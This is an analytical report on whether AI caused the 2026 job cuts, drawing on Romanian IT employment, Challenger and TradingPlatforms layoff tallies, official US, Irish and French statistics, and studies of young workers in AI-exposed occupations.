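IT employment in Romania peaked at 200,629 people in 2022 and fell by 10,477 in 2023, according to The Recursive's *Number of IT Employees in Romania Dropped by More Than 10,000*. Revenue rose 12% that year, so sales can grow while employment falls, even without much help from AI. By 2024, the latest year for which ANIS has published a total, employment had risen to 195,929. A loss of 2,500 jobs would be 1.3% of that total and less than a quarter of the fall in 2023.

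Agerpres' *România are circa 250.000 de specialiști în IT* (2026) gives a higher estimate of about 250,000 IT specialists. That figure probably includes self-employed people and those who do IT work for banks, shops or public bodies, so comparing it with the ANIS series would wrongly suggest a hiring boom.

Layoffs are also only one part of the normal movement of jobs. *Ce arată analiza datelor pentru 25.000 de companii de IT*, from Ziarul Financiar's corporate service, ZF Corporate, examines the accounts of more than 25,000 IT companies and finds net growth of 1,285 jobs in 2025. Its headline gives 12,478 dismissals and 11,193 hires, which would be a net loss, so the labels must be reversed. If 11,193 is the number of jobs lost, Romanian IT companies shed more than four times the disputed 2,500 in a year when the sector grew.

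The 500 largest companies added a net 1,909 jobs in 2025, which means the others lost about 620 between them. The decline was among smaller firms, although large employers make most of the headlines about layoffs. Companies in Cluj were hiring, while those in Timiș county were cutting jobs. It will not be clear whether total employment fell in 2026 until companies file their accounts for the year.

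IT remained Romania's best-paid field in the first half of 2026, despite the layoffs and the fall in hiring. High pay is weaker evidence of a healthy market than it seems, because average pay can rise when an industry stops hiring beginners. For example, if a team has eight experienced engineers on 17,000 lei a month and two juniors on 7,000, its average salary is 15,000 lei. If the juniors leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises to 17,000 lei without anyone getting a raise.

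## How often employers blamed AI, and what they meant

US employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced from January to November 2026, or 21% of the total. The figure covers every industry and comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, as reported in Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Challenger has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023 and had recorded 214,218 such cuts by the end of November, two-thirds of them in 2026. TradingPlatforms, a website that compares brokers, had linked 56% of the year's technology layoffs worldwide to AI by early August.

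Both tallies count AI-attributed cuts, meaning announced job cuts where the employer, or a tracker reading its statement, gives AI as a reason. They don't measure how many jobs AI has taken over.

### Challenger's count month by month

| Month of 2026 | Cuts for which employers named AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | About 7,600 | 108,435 | 7% |
| February | About 4,700 | 48,307 | 10% |
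| March | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August | 3,462 | 52,881 | 7% |
| September | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| Total | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

The AI counts for January and February are estimates based on published shares, and February's share comes from Eastern Mirror (2026). April's count comes from CME Group (2026) and June's from Blumenfeld. September's figures are differences between year-to-date totals.

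AI-attributed job cuts began climbing in March, when the number in CME Group's summary was more than three times February's. They peaked in May at the highest monthly number since tracking began, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026). Employers announced more than half of the year's AI-attributed cuts from March through May. Technology companies cited AI most, but FinTech companies also cited it for most of their 5,731 cuts in May.

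By October the monthly count of job cuts blamed on AI had fallen 97%. Total technology cuts fell less, by 85%, from 38,242 in May to about 5,600. AI tools did not get worse over the summer, so the count must depend heavily on which few companies are cutting and how they choose to explain the cuts.

By early August, the monthly count had fallen by more than two-thirds from its peak. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said that month in the firm's *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) that naming AI can win over investors but push away current and prospective employees, and that companies would become more careful as regulation took shape. The count then fell further and stayed low for three months. Employers may have become more careful about naming AI, as he predicted, or the layoffs of those months may have had little to do with it.

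The November rebound came mostly from outside technology. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts that month, so at least 14,000 of the 20,992 AI-attributed cuts came from other industries. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record, and one of them, Allstate, cited AI as a factor. Consumer-goods makers announced 16,807 cuts. Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 and gave AI as one reason.

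That one plan may account for many of the cuts attributed to AI that month. Blumenfeld lists 15,790 cuts in November in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) explains that the firm records the full announced figure even when a plan runs over several years. Many of the jobs in the November count may therefore not be cut until close to 2030, or may not be cut at all.

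### Comparing 2026 with 2025

Employers named AI for 160% more cuts than in the same months of 2025, when the count was 54,694, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026). Part of that rise probably comes from a change in wording. Challenger has another category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)", for cuts where a company blames new technology and only hints at AI. It put 20,219 cuts there in 2025 but only 12 in the first eight months of 2026. If all of those cuts are counted as AI cuts, the increase is about 90%.

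The share of all cuts attributed to AI rose even faster than the number, from 5% to 21%, partly because the 2025 total included roughly 300,000 government cuts, few of which recurred. Excluding government cuts, the share rose from about 6% to 21%, and most of that increase came from the higher number of cuts attributed to AI.

AI was the most common stated reason for job cuts in every month from March to July, and it still led for the year to date at the end of August. Market and economic conditions have probably overtaken it since. They were about 10,800 cuts behind AI at the end of August, then became the leading reason in each of the next three months. Even without September and October, market conditions account for about 130,400 cuts through November, including 25,107 in November itself. That is 12,000 fewer than AI's total for all eleven months. Market conditions would have closed this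 gap if employers blamed them for 14% of the cuts announced in September and October, a small share for the leading reason in both months.

### Why TradingPlatforms' share is so much higher

TradingPlatforms found that companies had cited AI as a factor in 91,215 of 163,427 technology layoffs (56%), according to IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026). Challenger's figure is 21%, mostly because its total also includes layoffs at hospitals, shops and government departments, which seldom mention AI. In health care, Challenger had attributed only 39 cuts to AI by July 2026, all at one Californian telehealth company.

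By the end of July, Challenger had recorded 112,713 AI-attributed job cuts across all industries and 149,023 technology job cuts for any reason. Its July report does not include the number of cuts that belong to both totals. If technology companies made four-fifths of the AI-attributed cuts, employers attributed about 60% of technology cuts to AI, slightly above TradingPlatforms' figure.

The two tallies also use different rules for attributing cuts to AI. Challenger puts each job cut under a single reason, so the cuts listed under each reason add up to the total. When an employer gives several reasons, Challenger has to pick one or divide the cuts between them. It counted a 7% reduction at Visa, the payments company, under AI because Visa attributed it to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work. Visa could have given that explanation before AI had done any of the work.

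TradingPlatforms uses the looser wording "cited as a factor", and IANS does not explain what qualifies. The tally's analyst, Stanislava Savisheva, said the cuts at Cisco, Monday.com and ServiceNow were blamed on AI, although Monday.com had denied that it was replacing people with AI. Such a count can include a large employer's entire layoff because the employer mentioned AI once. The tally lists 25,254 cuts at Oracle, which told shareholders that AI had reduced its workforce but did not say by how much. If TradingPlatforms counted all of those cuts as AI-related, removing them would lower the AI share of its tally from 56% to 40%.

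The choice of rule matters more than either publisher's arithmetic, as six of the year's large reductions show.

| Reduction | Jobs | Did the employer mention AI in explaining it? | Did it give AI as the main reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, year to May 2026 | About 21,000 | Yes | No |
| Amazon, January | About 16,000 | No | No |
| Meta, May | About 8,000 | Indirectly, through its "other investments" | No |
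| Microsoft, July | About 4,800 | Yes, partly to deny that AI was replacing the roles | No |
| Block, February | About 4,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Cisco, May | Just under 4,000 | Yes | Arguably |

Employers mentioned AI in reductions that account for 58% of these jobs, or 72% if Meta is included. The share falls to between 7% and 14% if we count only reductions for which the employer gave AI as the main reason. Employers said that AI had taken over the work for only part of Block's cuts and an unknown part of Oracle's.

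Challenger's count of AI-attributed cuts depends heavily on how employers word their announcements. It recorded only about 7,600 such cuts in January, so it cannot have included Amazon's 16,000, although Amazon had mentioned AI when it announced the October 2025 round of the same programme.

Neither publisher is a statistical agency. Challenger sells its services to employers that are laying people off, and its monthly report brings it a lot of publicity. But it publishes a full breakdown by reason and explains some of its difficult decisions, which makes its count easier to check. Fortune (2025) noted that Challenger's data are known to be volatile, so a single month's AI share deserves little weight. TradingPlatforms' tally is useful mainly as a sign of how often technology companies mention AI when they cut jobs.

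### What "because of AI" can mean

Commenting on the April figures in a statement published by CFO Brew, Andy Challenger said that whether or not individual jobs are being replaced by AI, "the money for those roles is." He meant that a company can lay people off because of AI even if their work is no easier to automate than before.

A company can truthfully say it cut jobs because of AI if AI now does the work, or if it cut the jobs to help pay for AI. In the first case, a chatbot might answer the questions that ten support workers used to answer. In the second, a software company might dismiss ten event planners who cost it $1.5 million a year and spend the money on AI chips. AI would not be doing the planners' work, so the company may hold fewer conferences or ask its remaining planners to work harder.

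HR Dive reported that Andy Challenger, in a report on the first half of the year, described companies as restructuring around AI, automating roles and moving budgets towards new capabilities. These descriptions overlap with the four claims that Block and other software firms made, and Challenger's count puts all of them under one heading.

The difference affects whether laid-off workers can find similar work. If AI can do a job at one company, other employers will probably stop hiring for it as the tools spread. If the company cut the job only to save the salary, other employers may still want the same skills, and the job could return when spending on data centres slows.

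The claim about money is also harder to disprove, because companies do not report which savings pay for which spending. Meta, for example, could have built nearly all its data centres without the layoffs, but the savings do help its profits. Whether AI caused the layoffs depends on whether Meta would have cut those jobs if it had been building less, which outsiders cannot know.

### Other explanations for the same layoffs

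Challenger's breakdown has no heading for excessive pandemic hiring, interest rates or investor pressure, so job cuts made for those reasons have to go under another heading, such as restructuring or AI. Readers therefore can't use the count to rule out those explanations.

Pandemic hiring is the explanation with the most obvious support, because so many technology companies grew quickly in 2020 and 2021. RTÉ's *Big fears in Big Tech sector over Artificial Intelligence job losses* (2026) reports that some analysts think certain companies are still overstaffed. Dermot O'Leary, chief economist at the Irish stockbroker Goodbody, told RTÉ that employment in Ireland's technology sector was still a third above its pre-pandemic level, even after a sharp fall. But some of that growth surely reflects a bigger industry and not surplus staff. The explanation also becomes weaker each year, because any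 company that still had surplus staff in 2026 had kept them through several rounds of layoffs across the industry.

Higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive and reduce what investors will pay for profits that are years away. In autumn 2025, Andy Challenger hoped rate cuts might help steady the job market by the end of the year, as PYMNTS's *Cost Increases and AI Contribute to ‘Stagnating Labor Market’* reported. Employers instead announced about 260,000 job cuts in the fourth quarter, up from 202,000 in the third. US inflation was 3.8% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), which gives little reason to expect very low interest rates soon. Rates should matter most to startups that depend on outside funding and to heavy borrowers such as Oracle. They do less to explain job cuts at Cisco or Amazon, which were making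 large profits.

Employers almost never give offshoring, the transfer of work to a cheaper country, as a reason for cuts. Challenger recorded only 686 cuts for international relocation in the first eight months of 2026, about 0.1% of the total. The true number is probably higher, since few American companies want to announce that they are sending jobs abroad, and they may announce a dismissal in Texas and a new hire in India separately. Intel, for example, is moving assembly and testing work from Costa Rica to Vietnam and Malaysia. However, Oracle's cuts in Romania and India are hard to explain as a simple transfer from expensive countries to cheap ones. Job advertisements showing that a company was hiring for the same roles elsewhere would be better evidence.

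Weak demand is a common explanation for layoffs across the economy, but a poor one for those at the largest technology companies. Employers blamed market and economic conditions for 105,335 cuts through August. CBS News (2026) reports that Andy Challenger also pointed to President Trump's changing tariffs and the Iran war. Demand was clearly a problem at Endava, which had engineers without projects, and at Microsoft's Xbox division. But sales were growing at Oracle, Meta, Amazon and Cisco when they cut jobs.

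Investor pressure could affect both whether a company cuts jobs and the reason it gives. Savisheva argues that investors now approve of large layoffs if the company presents them as "some kind of pivot toward AI", IANS reports. As evidence, TradingPlatforms cites a 17% rise in Cisco's shares after it announced its cuts, a 2.3% rise at Monday.com and a rise of about 9% at ServiceNow over the following week. These examples are weak. Cisco reported record quarterly revenue on the day of its announcement, which could explain most of the rise, and a 2.3% move is small for a software company. A fair test would compare many companies that blamed AI with similar companies that gave another reason for their layoffs.

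Several of these explanations can apply to the same company. A business that hired too many people in 2021 may keep paying them until its data centres start to reduce profits, then cut jobs and present the cuts as preparation for AI.

### The charge of AI washing

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has accused companies of AI washing, or blaming AI for layoffs that would have happened anyway. He said almost every company making layoffs blames AI "whether or not it really is about AI", RTÉ reports. He added that he did not know the percentage, and that AI was also causing "some real displacement" of different kinds of jobs.

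Altman exaggerates how common the practice is. Employers gave reasons other than AI for 79% of the cuts in Challenger's 2026 count, and for 97% in October. Even TradingPlatforms, with its loose rule, found no link to AI in 44% of technology layoffs. Altman's interests are also mixed. OpenAI benefits if businesses think its products can do a lot of work, but it faces a political problem if voters think those products are destroying jobs.

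The charge is more convincing for some individual companies. Monday.com and Block each gave conflicting accounts, less than a year apart, of how AI affected the number of people they needed. Either company may have changed its mind for good reasons as the tools improved, but a public explanation that changes so quickly is poor evidence of what caused the layoffs.

Spending on AI complicates the definition of AI washing. If Meta laid off 8,000 people to protect its profits from the cost of data centres, then AI contributed to the layoffs and it would be wrong to call them AI washing, but they shouldn't be counted as jobs that AI can now do either. Much of the argument over AI washing comes from assuming that layoffs must be one or the other.

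There is also evidence of real displacement, and the strongest is from Salesforce's customer support and Oracle's statement to its shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg said in January that Meta was starting to see projects that once needed big teams completed by "a single very talented person". This is weaker evidence because he was describing a few projects, and the AI agents he was counting on went on to develop more slowly than he expected.

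Employers can also hide AI's part in a layoff. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated the jobs of 12 nurses who did utilization review (checking whether a patient's care is necessary). It had adopted software from Datavant, a company that advertises its AI tools. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which the hospital's leaders called misleading. Challenger put the 12 jobs under "possibly AI" because Montefiore had not made clear which product it was using. Employers have a reason not to mention AI if they have a union contract or worried staff, or if they must answer a question about automation on a state layoff notice, as in New York.

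Challenger's total therefore includes layoffs that AI did not cause and misses some that it did, and nobody has shown which group is larger. Elena Magrini, an economist at the job-market data company Lightcast, says there is no sign in the labour data that AI is replacing workers on a large scale, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). That makes enormous hidden displacement unlikely, but a few tens of thousands of lost jobs would be hard to see in an economy as large as the American one.

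### Testing one company's claim

Four questions help to judge whether AI replaced the people in a particular layoff.

1. **Which tasks changed?** The employer should be able to name work that its staff did before and that software does now. Human Resources Director makes a similar point about AI projects in general, arguing that a plan which cannot name the work it redesigns looks a lot like plain cost cutting.
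2. **When did the tools arrive?** Staff should have been using them before the layoffs, for long enough to show that they worked. If the tools are still in development, the company is acting on a forecast.
3. **Did output hold?** The best measure is close to the work itself, such as the number of support cases resolved and how many customers had to ask again. Total revenue is a poor measure, because it can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with the people who left.
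4. **Did the jobs reappear elsewhere?** If the company hires contractors, opens the same roles in another country or advertises them again a year later, people are still doing the work.

Salesforce's claim about support is strong on the first question, because answering customers is a specific task. Block can point to coding tools it had used for about 18 months, but it also cut many people who did not write code, and it has said much less about their tasks. At Montefiore the task and the software are both known, so the dispute could be settled by finding out what the software does and who now handles the cases it cannot decide.

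The last two questions can't be answered yet for Procter & Gamble because its plan is too recent. It would be reasonable to ask the company now which factory and warehouse tasks it expects to automate, and to check before 2030 whether suppliers or temporary workers have taken over those tasks.

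## What employment statistics show

US employers laid off or dismissed 12.1 million people from January to July 2026, 1.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to government figures in USAFacts' *How many people are laid off in the each month?* (2026). In July, 1% of employees lost their jobs this way, slightly below the average of 1.1% for the previous twelve months. These figures show no sign of a national wave of dismissals.

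The official layoff totals would look much the same without the technology layoffs. A change of 1.4% is about 170,000 people, and Challenger had recorded 149,023 technology cuts by the end of July. Even if all of these had already happened, and in the United States, they would make up only 1.2% of the official total. The cuts Challenger recorded in all industries over the same seven months, about 477,000, equal only 4% of the official total, which also includes temporary layoffs and dismissals for poor performance.

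Figures for individual industries are more useful. The July layoff rate in information, the industry that includes software publishers and search engines, was above its average for the previous three years. The rates in manufacturing, retail and finance were below their averages for the same period.

A Gallup survey from early 2026, reported in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* (James and Pendell, 2026), also suggests that technology workers were at greater risk of being laid off. They made up 13% of people who were out of work because of a layoff, but only 6% of people with jobs. The gap could also arise if they took longer than others to find new work, so it doesn't prove that they were twice as likely to be laid off. Only 1% of the laid-off respondents named AI or automation as the main reason, though employees may not know why their employer chose them.

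### Announced cuts without the government

Announced cuts fell 41% through November, much more sharply than actual layoffs, mainly because the US government had made exceptional cuts in 2025. Blumenfeld reports 23,794 government cuts through November 2026, down 92%, which implies about 297,000 a year earlier. Without government cuts, the decline in announced cuts is considerably smaller.

| Cuts announced from January to November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
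|---|---|---|---|
| All employers | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| All except government | About 873,000 | 668,716 | About −23% |
| Technology | 153,536 | 178,450 | +16% |
| All except government and technology | About 720,000 | 490,266 | About −32% |

Because the published 92% is a rounded number, the fall without government could be anywhere from 22% to 25%.

Announced cuts in retail and warehousing each fell by 77%, which accounts for about three-fifths of the decline in the last row. When those two industries are also excluded, cuts in the remaining industries fell by about 16%. The rise in technology cuts was therefore unusual, and technology's share of all non-government cuts went from about 18% to 27%.

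Most industries announced fewer job cuts in 2026 than the year before, even though offices in every industry were using the same AI tools. This is some evidence against the idea that AI was causing mass layoffs across the economy. But employers that need fewer people can also stop hiring, which Challenger's count of cuts would not include.

### Software, information and Irish technology jobs

Employment in the US information industry was 2.74 million in November 2026, 109,000 (just under 4%) lower than a year earlier. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026), which uses Bureau of Labor Statistics data, notes that this is about the same as in 2015. The industry lost an average of about 11,000 jobs a month in the nine months to August, then a little over 2,000 a month from September to November. Layoffs counted by TrueUp also slowed over the summer.

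The information industry is a poor match for what most people mean by technology. It includes film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies, and leaves out many programmers. The government classifies each workplace by its main activity, so a software engineer who moves from a software publisher to a bank is no longer counted in the information industry. Wolf Richter, who runs Wolf Street, thinks many of the workers missing from the information industry are doing similar jobs in other industry categories. One of these, professional and business services, grew by 197,000 jobs over the year to 22.59 million, though it also includes lawyers, architects and accountants.

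Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reported in March that employment in computer programming had begun to fall over the previous two years in both France and the United States, while the value of the industry's output was rising. Most of the decline appeared to affect young people entering the field. This pattern could arise if AI let each programmer produce more, or if companies had surplus staff from the pandemic and could increase output for a while without recruiting.

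The fall was steeper in Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European offices. Employment in information and communication dropped by 20,300, or 10.7%, in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to official figures reported by RTÉ. Programming and consultancy accounted for 16,200 of that drop. Across the whole country, the number of unemployed people rose by 17,600 to 141,800, an unemployment rate of 4.9%.

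The layoffs that made the news account for very little of the fall. RTÉ lists about 450 Irish jobs at risk in Amazon's two large rounds, which is 2% of the fall. Oracle and Meta put about 500 more at risk, but after the quarter had ended. Apart from any error in the household survey, the rest of the decline must have come from less publicized layoffs, contracts that ended and departing workers whom employers did not replace.

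A survey by the recruitment site IrishJobs found that 56% of IT and telecoms employers had increased hiring over the previous six months. However, almost half of employers across all industries had cut the number of entry-level and graduate roles, citing both labour costs and AI.

### How employment can fall without layoffs

Suppose a company employs 100 programmers aged 22 to 25. In a normal year 25 of them turn 26 and another 15 resign, so the company hires 40 people in that age group to keep the number steady. If it hires only 25 one year, the group will shrink to 85 even though the company has dismissed nobody, and no layoff tracker will record the change.

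James and Pendell note that US employers made 5.5 million hires and 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026, so a 10% fall in hiring would reduce employment more in a month than a 25% rise in layoffs. Hiring also depends on how many people resign. When workers stay in their jobs because they worry they won't find better ones, fewer vacancies open up for newcomers.

The job market can therefore be bad for young people even when layoffs are low. To find out whether AI is contributing, researchers have compared young workers in jobs where AI could do much of the work with young workers in jobs where it could not.

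### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known comparison, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), from Stanford University, uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. The sample covers 3.5 million to 5 million employees a month at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a large language model could do or speed up.

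French researchers Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied hiring on permanent contracts in more than 1,500 occupations for *Generative AI*, a paper the Banque de France published in October 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, they used administrative records from January 2019 to March 2026 and had a language model rate how much of each job AI could do.

| Change since November 2022 | More exposed occupations | Less exposed occupations |
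|---|---|---|
| US employment, ages 22 to 25 | −11% | +10% |
| French permanent hires, ages 21 to 29 | −28% | −7.5% |
| French permanent contracts ending, ages 21 to 29 | −23% | −6% |

The press usually reports the American result as a gap of 19%. If young workers' employment in the exposed occupations had grown as fast as in the others, every 100 jobs would have become 110. There were 89 instead, which is 19% fewer. This does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. In the sample as a whole, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%.

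Older workers had no comparable gap. Total employment at the firms in the sample rose about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there has been no widespread displacement of workers by AI. But the gap among the young has been widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. (Earlier versions of the paper gave 13% and 16%, but those came from a different calculation.)

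Reduced hiring explains the American gap. Young people became less likely to leave their jobs, by resignation or dismissal, and the decline was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. If employers had been replacing young staff with AI, departures should have risen. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one study, by Hyman and colleagues, that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated Californians in exposed jobs.

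The French figures show the same kind of slowdown. A large fall in hiring need not reduce headcount, because departures can fall too. For example, an exposed occupation with 100 hires and 90 departures a year would have 72 hires and about 69 departures after the changes in the table, so it would still grow, but by about three people a year instead of ten. This is consistent with the French team's other finding that total employment at firms reporting intensive use of AI did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

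Le Monde Informatique puts the drop at about 75,000 permanent hires a year in the most exposed occupations. Not all of this drop can be attributed to AI. If 75,000 is the whole 28% fall, about 20,000 of those hires would have been lost even if hiring in the exposed occupations had fallen only as fast as in the less exposed ones. The other 55,000 or so reflect the combined effect of AI and everything else that affected exposed occupations in particular. Some of these occupations, such as journalism and translation, were under pressure before 2022.

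Neither study gives much reason to blame AI for the large technology layoffs of 2026. The American gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so cuts at companies like Meta do not explain it. And Meta laid off many managers, who are seldom in their early twenties. If AI caused those cuts, it did so in a different way from the one visible in the payroll data.

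### Whether AI caused the gap

Occupations exposed to AI have other things in common. Many require a degree, many allow remote work, and some belong to industries that hired heavily when borrowing was cheap. Any of these could have led employers to hire fewer young workers.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued in January that rising interest rates explained the Stanford results more plausibly than AI did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since tested this by comparing occupations that are similarly sensitive to interest rates. Young people's employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth before this adjustment, and 17.8 points less after it. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. Interest rates may have contributed at the start, but they no longer look like the main cause.

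Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. When the researchers allow for the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree, the 17.9-point difference falls to 9.1 points. When they also allow for interest rates and remote work, it falls to 8.0 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Employers may have wanted fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, which somewhat supports the AI explanation.

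The data have two other weaknesses. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, though the difference was back to roughly its earlier level by November 2022. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than the average employer, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The researchers say in their summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that this discrepancy is greatest in education, health care and public administration.

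Canadian evidence gives less reason to suspect AI. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study from January 2026, compared jobs that AI could plausibly take over with other jobs. Employment generally grew in both groups between November 2022 and December 2025. In November 2026 the agency reported no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, a finding MoneySense covered in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

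Canadian employers have been hiring less both in jobs exposed to AI and in jobs with little exposure, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, which also mentions trade disputes and weak consumer confidence. Almost 90% of Canadian firms that had adopted AI reported no change in their number of employees. A general hiring slump could still hide a small AI effect. The Banque du Canada's *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* finds little sign of a large effect, but some hints that certain people are having more trouble finding work in the most exposed occupations.

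The 2026 study that contrasts most directly with the Stanford paper is Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, which also uses American data. It examined unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, using the government's monthly household survey. Fairlie and Wu chose the summer because graduates' unemployment is especially high then, and 2026 because it might be the first year in which workplaces used AI enough for an effect to be detectable.

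Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

Both American studies can be right, because they measure different things. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but took a job in a hotel counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data, but isn't counted in an exposed occupation in the payroll records. Household surveys also include relatively few recent graduates, so they could miss a modest rise in their unemployment. But a sudden, large rise in unemployment among graduates, which several business leaders had predicted for 2026, is unlikely given Fairlie and Wu's result.

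On balance, there is good evidence that employers in the United States and France have cut back on hiring young people in occupations exposed to AI. The evidence that AI is the reason is weaker, though the age pattern is hard to explain by interest rates alone. None of these studies finds that AI has caused large numbers of layoffs.

### Exposure is not use

Most of this research relies on exposure scores, which estimate what AI could do in an occupation. Claims clerks at two insurance companies would have the same score even if one company used AI to read half its claims and the other banned AI. If each company employed 100 clerks and laid off 20 after losing customers, a study based on these scores would record a fall in employment in an exposed occupation, although AI had caused none of the layoffs.

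Surveys show that workers use AI less than their exposure to it would suggest. *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026) reports that 35.9% of Canadian workers used generative AI for their job in the year to March 2026, as did 65.6% of those in professional, scientific and technical services. But a quarter of the users applied it to almost none of their tasks, according to *StatCan's first AI workforce survey finds AI still has to prove its place* (Friesen, 2026), so about 27% of all workers used it for more than a token amount.

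French companies report something similar. Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% of firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI early in the year, some only as an experiment. Of the firms using it, 31% had already seen productivity gains, or about a fifth of all firms surveyed. In June, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concluded that research could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because adoption was limited.

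In addition to measuring exposure to AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on what people ask its Claude models to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to the model, but did not show the same decline where they mostly use it for help. This is the paper's best evidence that AI itself is involved. However, a request for computer code may come from a student or a shop owner, so the data don't show whether the firms that stopped hiring young programmers were the ones using AI.

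Studies of individual firms come closer to measuring AI's effect. A 2025 study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, summarized by AI World, followed 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. It counted a firm as an AI adopter if the firm had advertised for people to integrate AI into its business. Junior hiring slowed sharply at those firms from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing. However, a job advertisement is only a rough sign of adoption, and early 2023 is very soon after ChatGPT's release for AI to have changed how many juniors a firm needed.

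Companies also choose whether to adopt AI, which makes simple comparisons unreliable. Banque de France (2026) found that euro-area manufacturers and service companies that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. AI may have helped them expand, but companies that are already growing may have more money to spend on it. Genre and Parpais report that French firms as a whole expect AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years.

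In the Gallup survey, technology employees who used AI less than once a month were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it more often. Employers may be keeping the people who have learned the tools, or the infrequent users may have worked in declining teams, where they had less reason to learn them.

### What data on AI use and dismissals would add

Better evidence would combine a company's records of AI use with its personnel records. For each team, researchers would need to know when employees got an AI tool and which tasks they used it for. They would also need the date of every hire, resignation and dismissal, and a record of any contractors who took over the work.

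Researchers could test the main explanations for the technology layoffs with data on each team's AI use and dismissals over time. If AI was replacing people, dismissals should be most common in the teams that had given the most work to AI tools, and should come after those teams began using them. If a company was instead cutting its payroll to offset the cost of data centres, dismissals should be almost as common in teams that hardly used AI. Oracle, Meta and Block presumably already hold most of the necessary records.

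Even these records could mislead, because a manager who has already decided to shrink a team may give it an AI tool for that reason. The decision to shrink the team would then explain both the tool and the dismissals. The best remedy is a rollout whose timing is unrelated to staffing. For example, if a company could train only half of its support offices in January and the rest in July, staffing at the offices that waited would show what would have happened at the others without the tool.

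Employers may also cut jobs before the AI tools arrive. Meta's managers planned cuts around AI agents, which then developed more slowly than the managers had expected. Comparing teams before and after a rollout would miss such early cuts. It would also miss jobs lost at other companies, such as any at Romanian outsourcing firms whose foreign clients need them less because of AI.

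## Whether the cuts paid off for the companies

Companies often recover the cost of layoffs within a year. At Meta, for example, the severance bill equals about three and a half months of the estimated savings. No study has yet shown whether companies can do as much, and earn as much, without the people they laid off in 2026. Early evidence from programmers' output, share prices and a survey of executives gives little support to the idea that cutting staff is what makes AI profitable.

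### What programmers produce with AI

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. The measure was pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

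The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not go up either. But AI may not account for the whole 2.09-fold increase. Part of it occurred among all developers in the same months, whether or not they used the tools, so He and colleagues put AI's effect at between 1.5 times and the full 2.09 times.

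The gains were also uneven. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer collections of code but by only 12% in those created before 2022, too little to distinguish from no effect. A company like Oracle, with decades of older software to maintain, might therefore gain less than the company studied.

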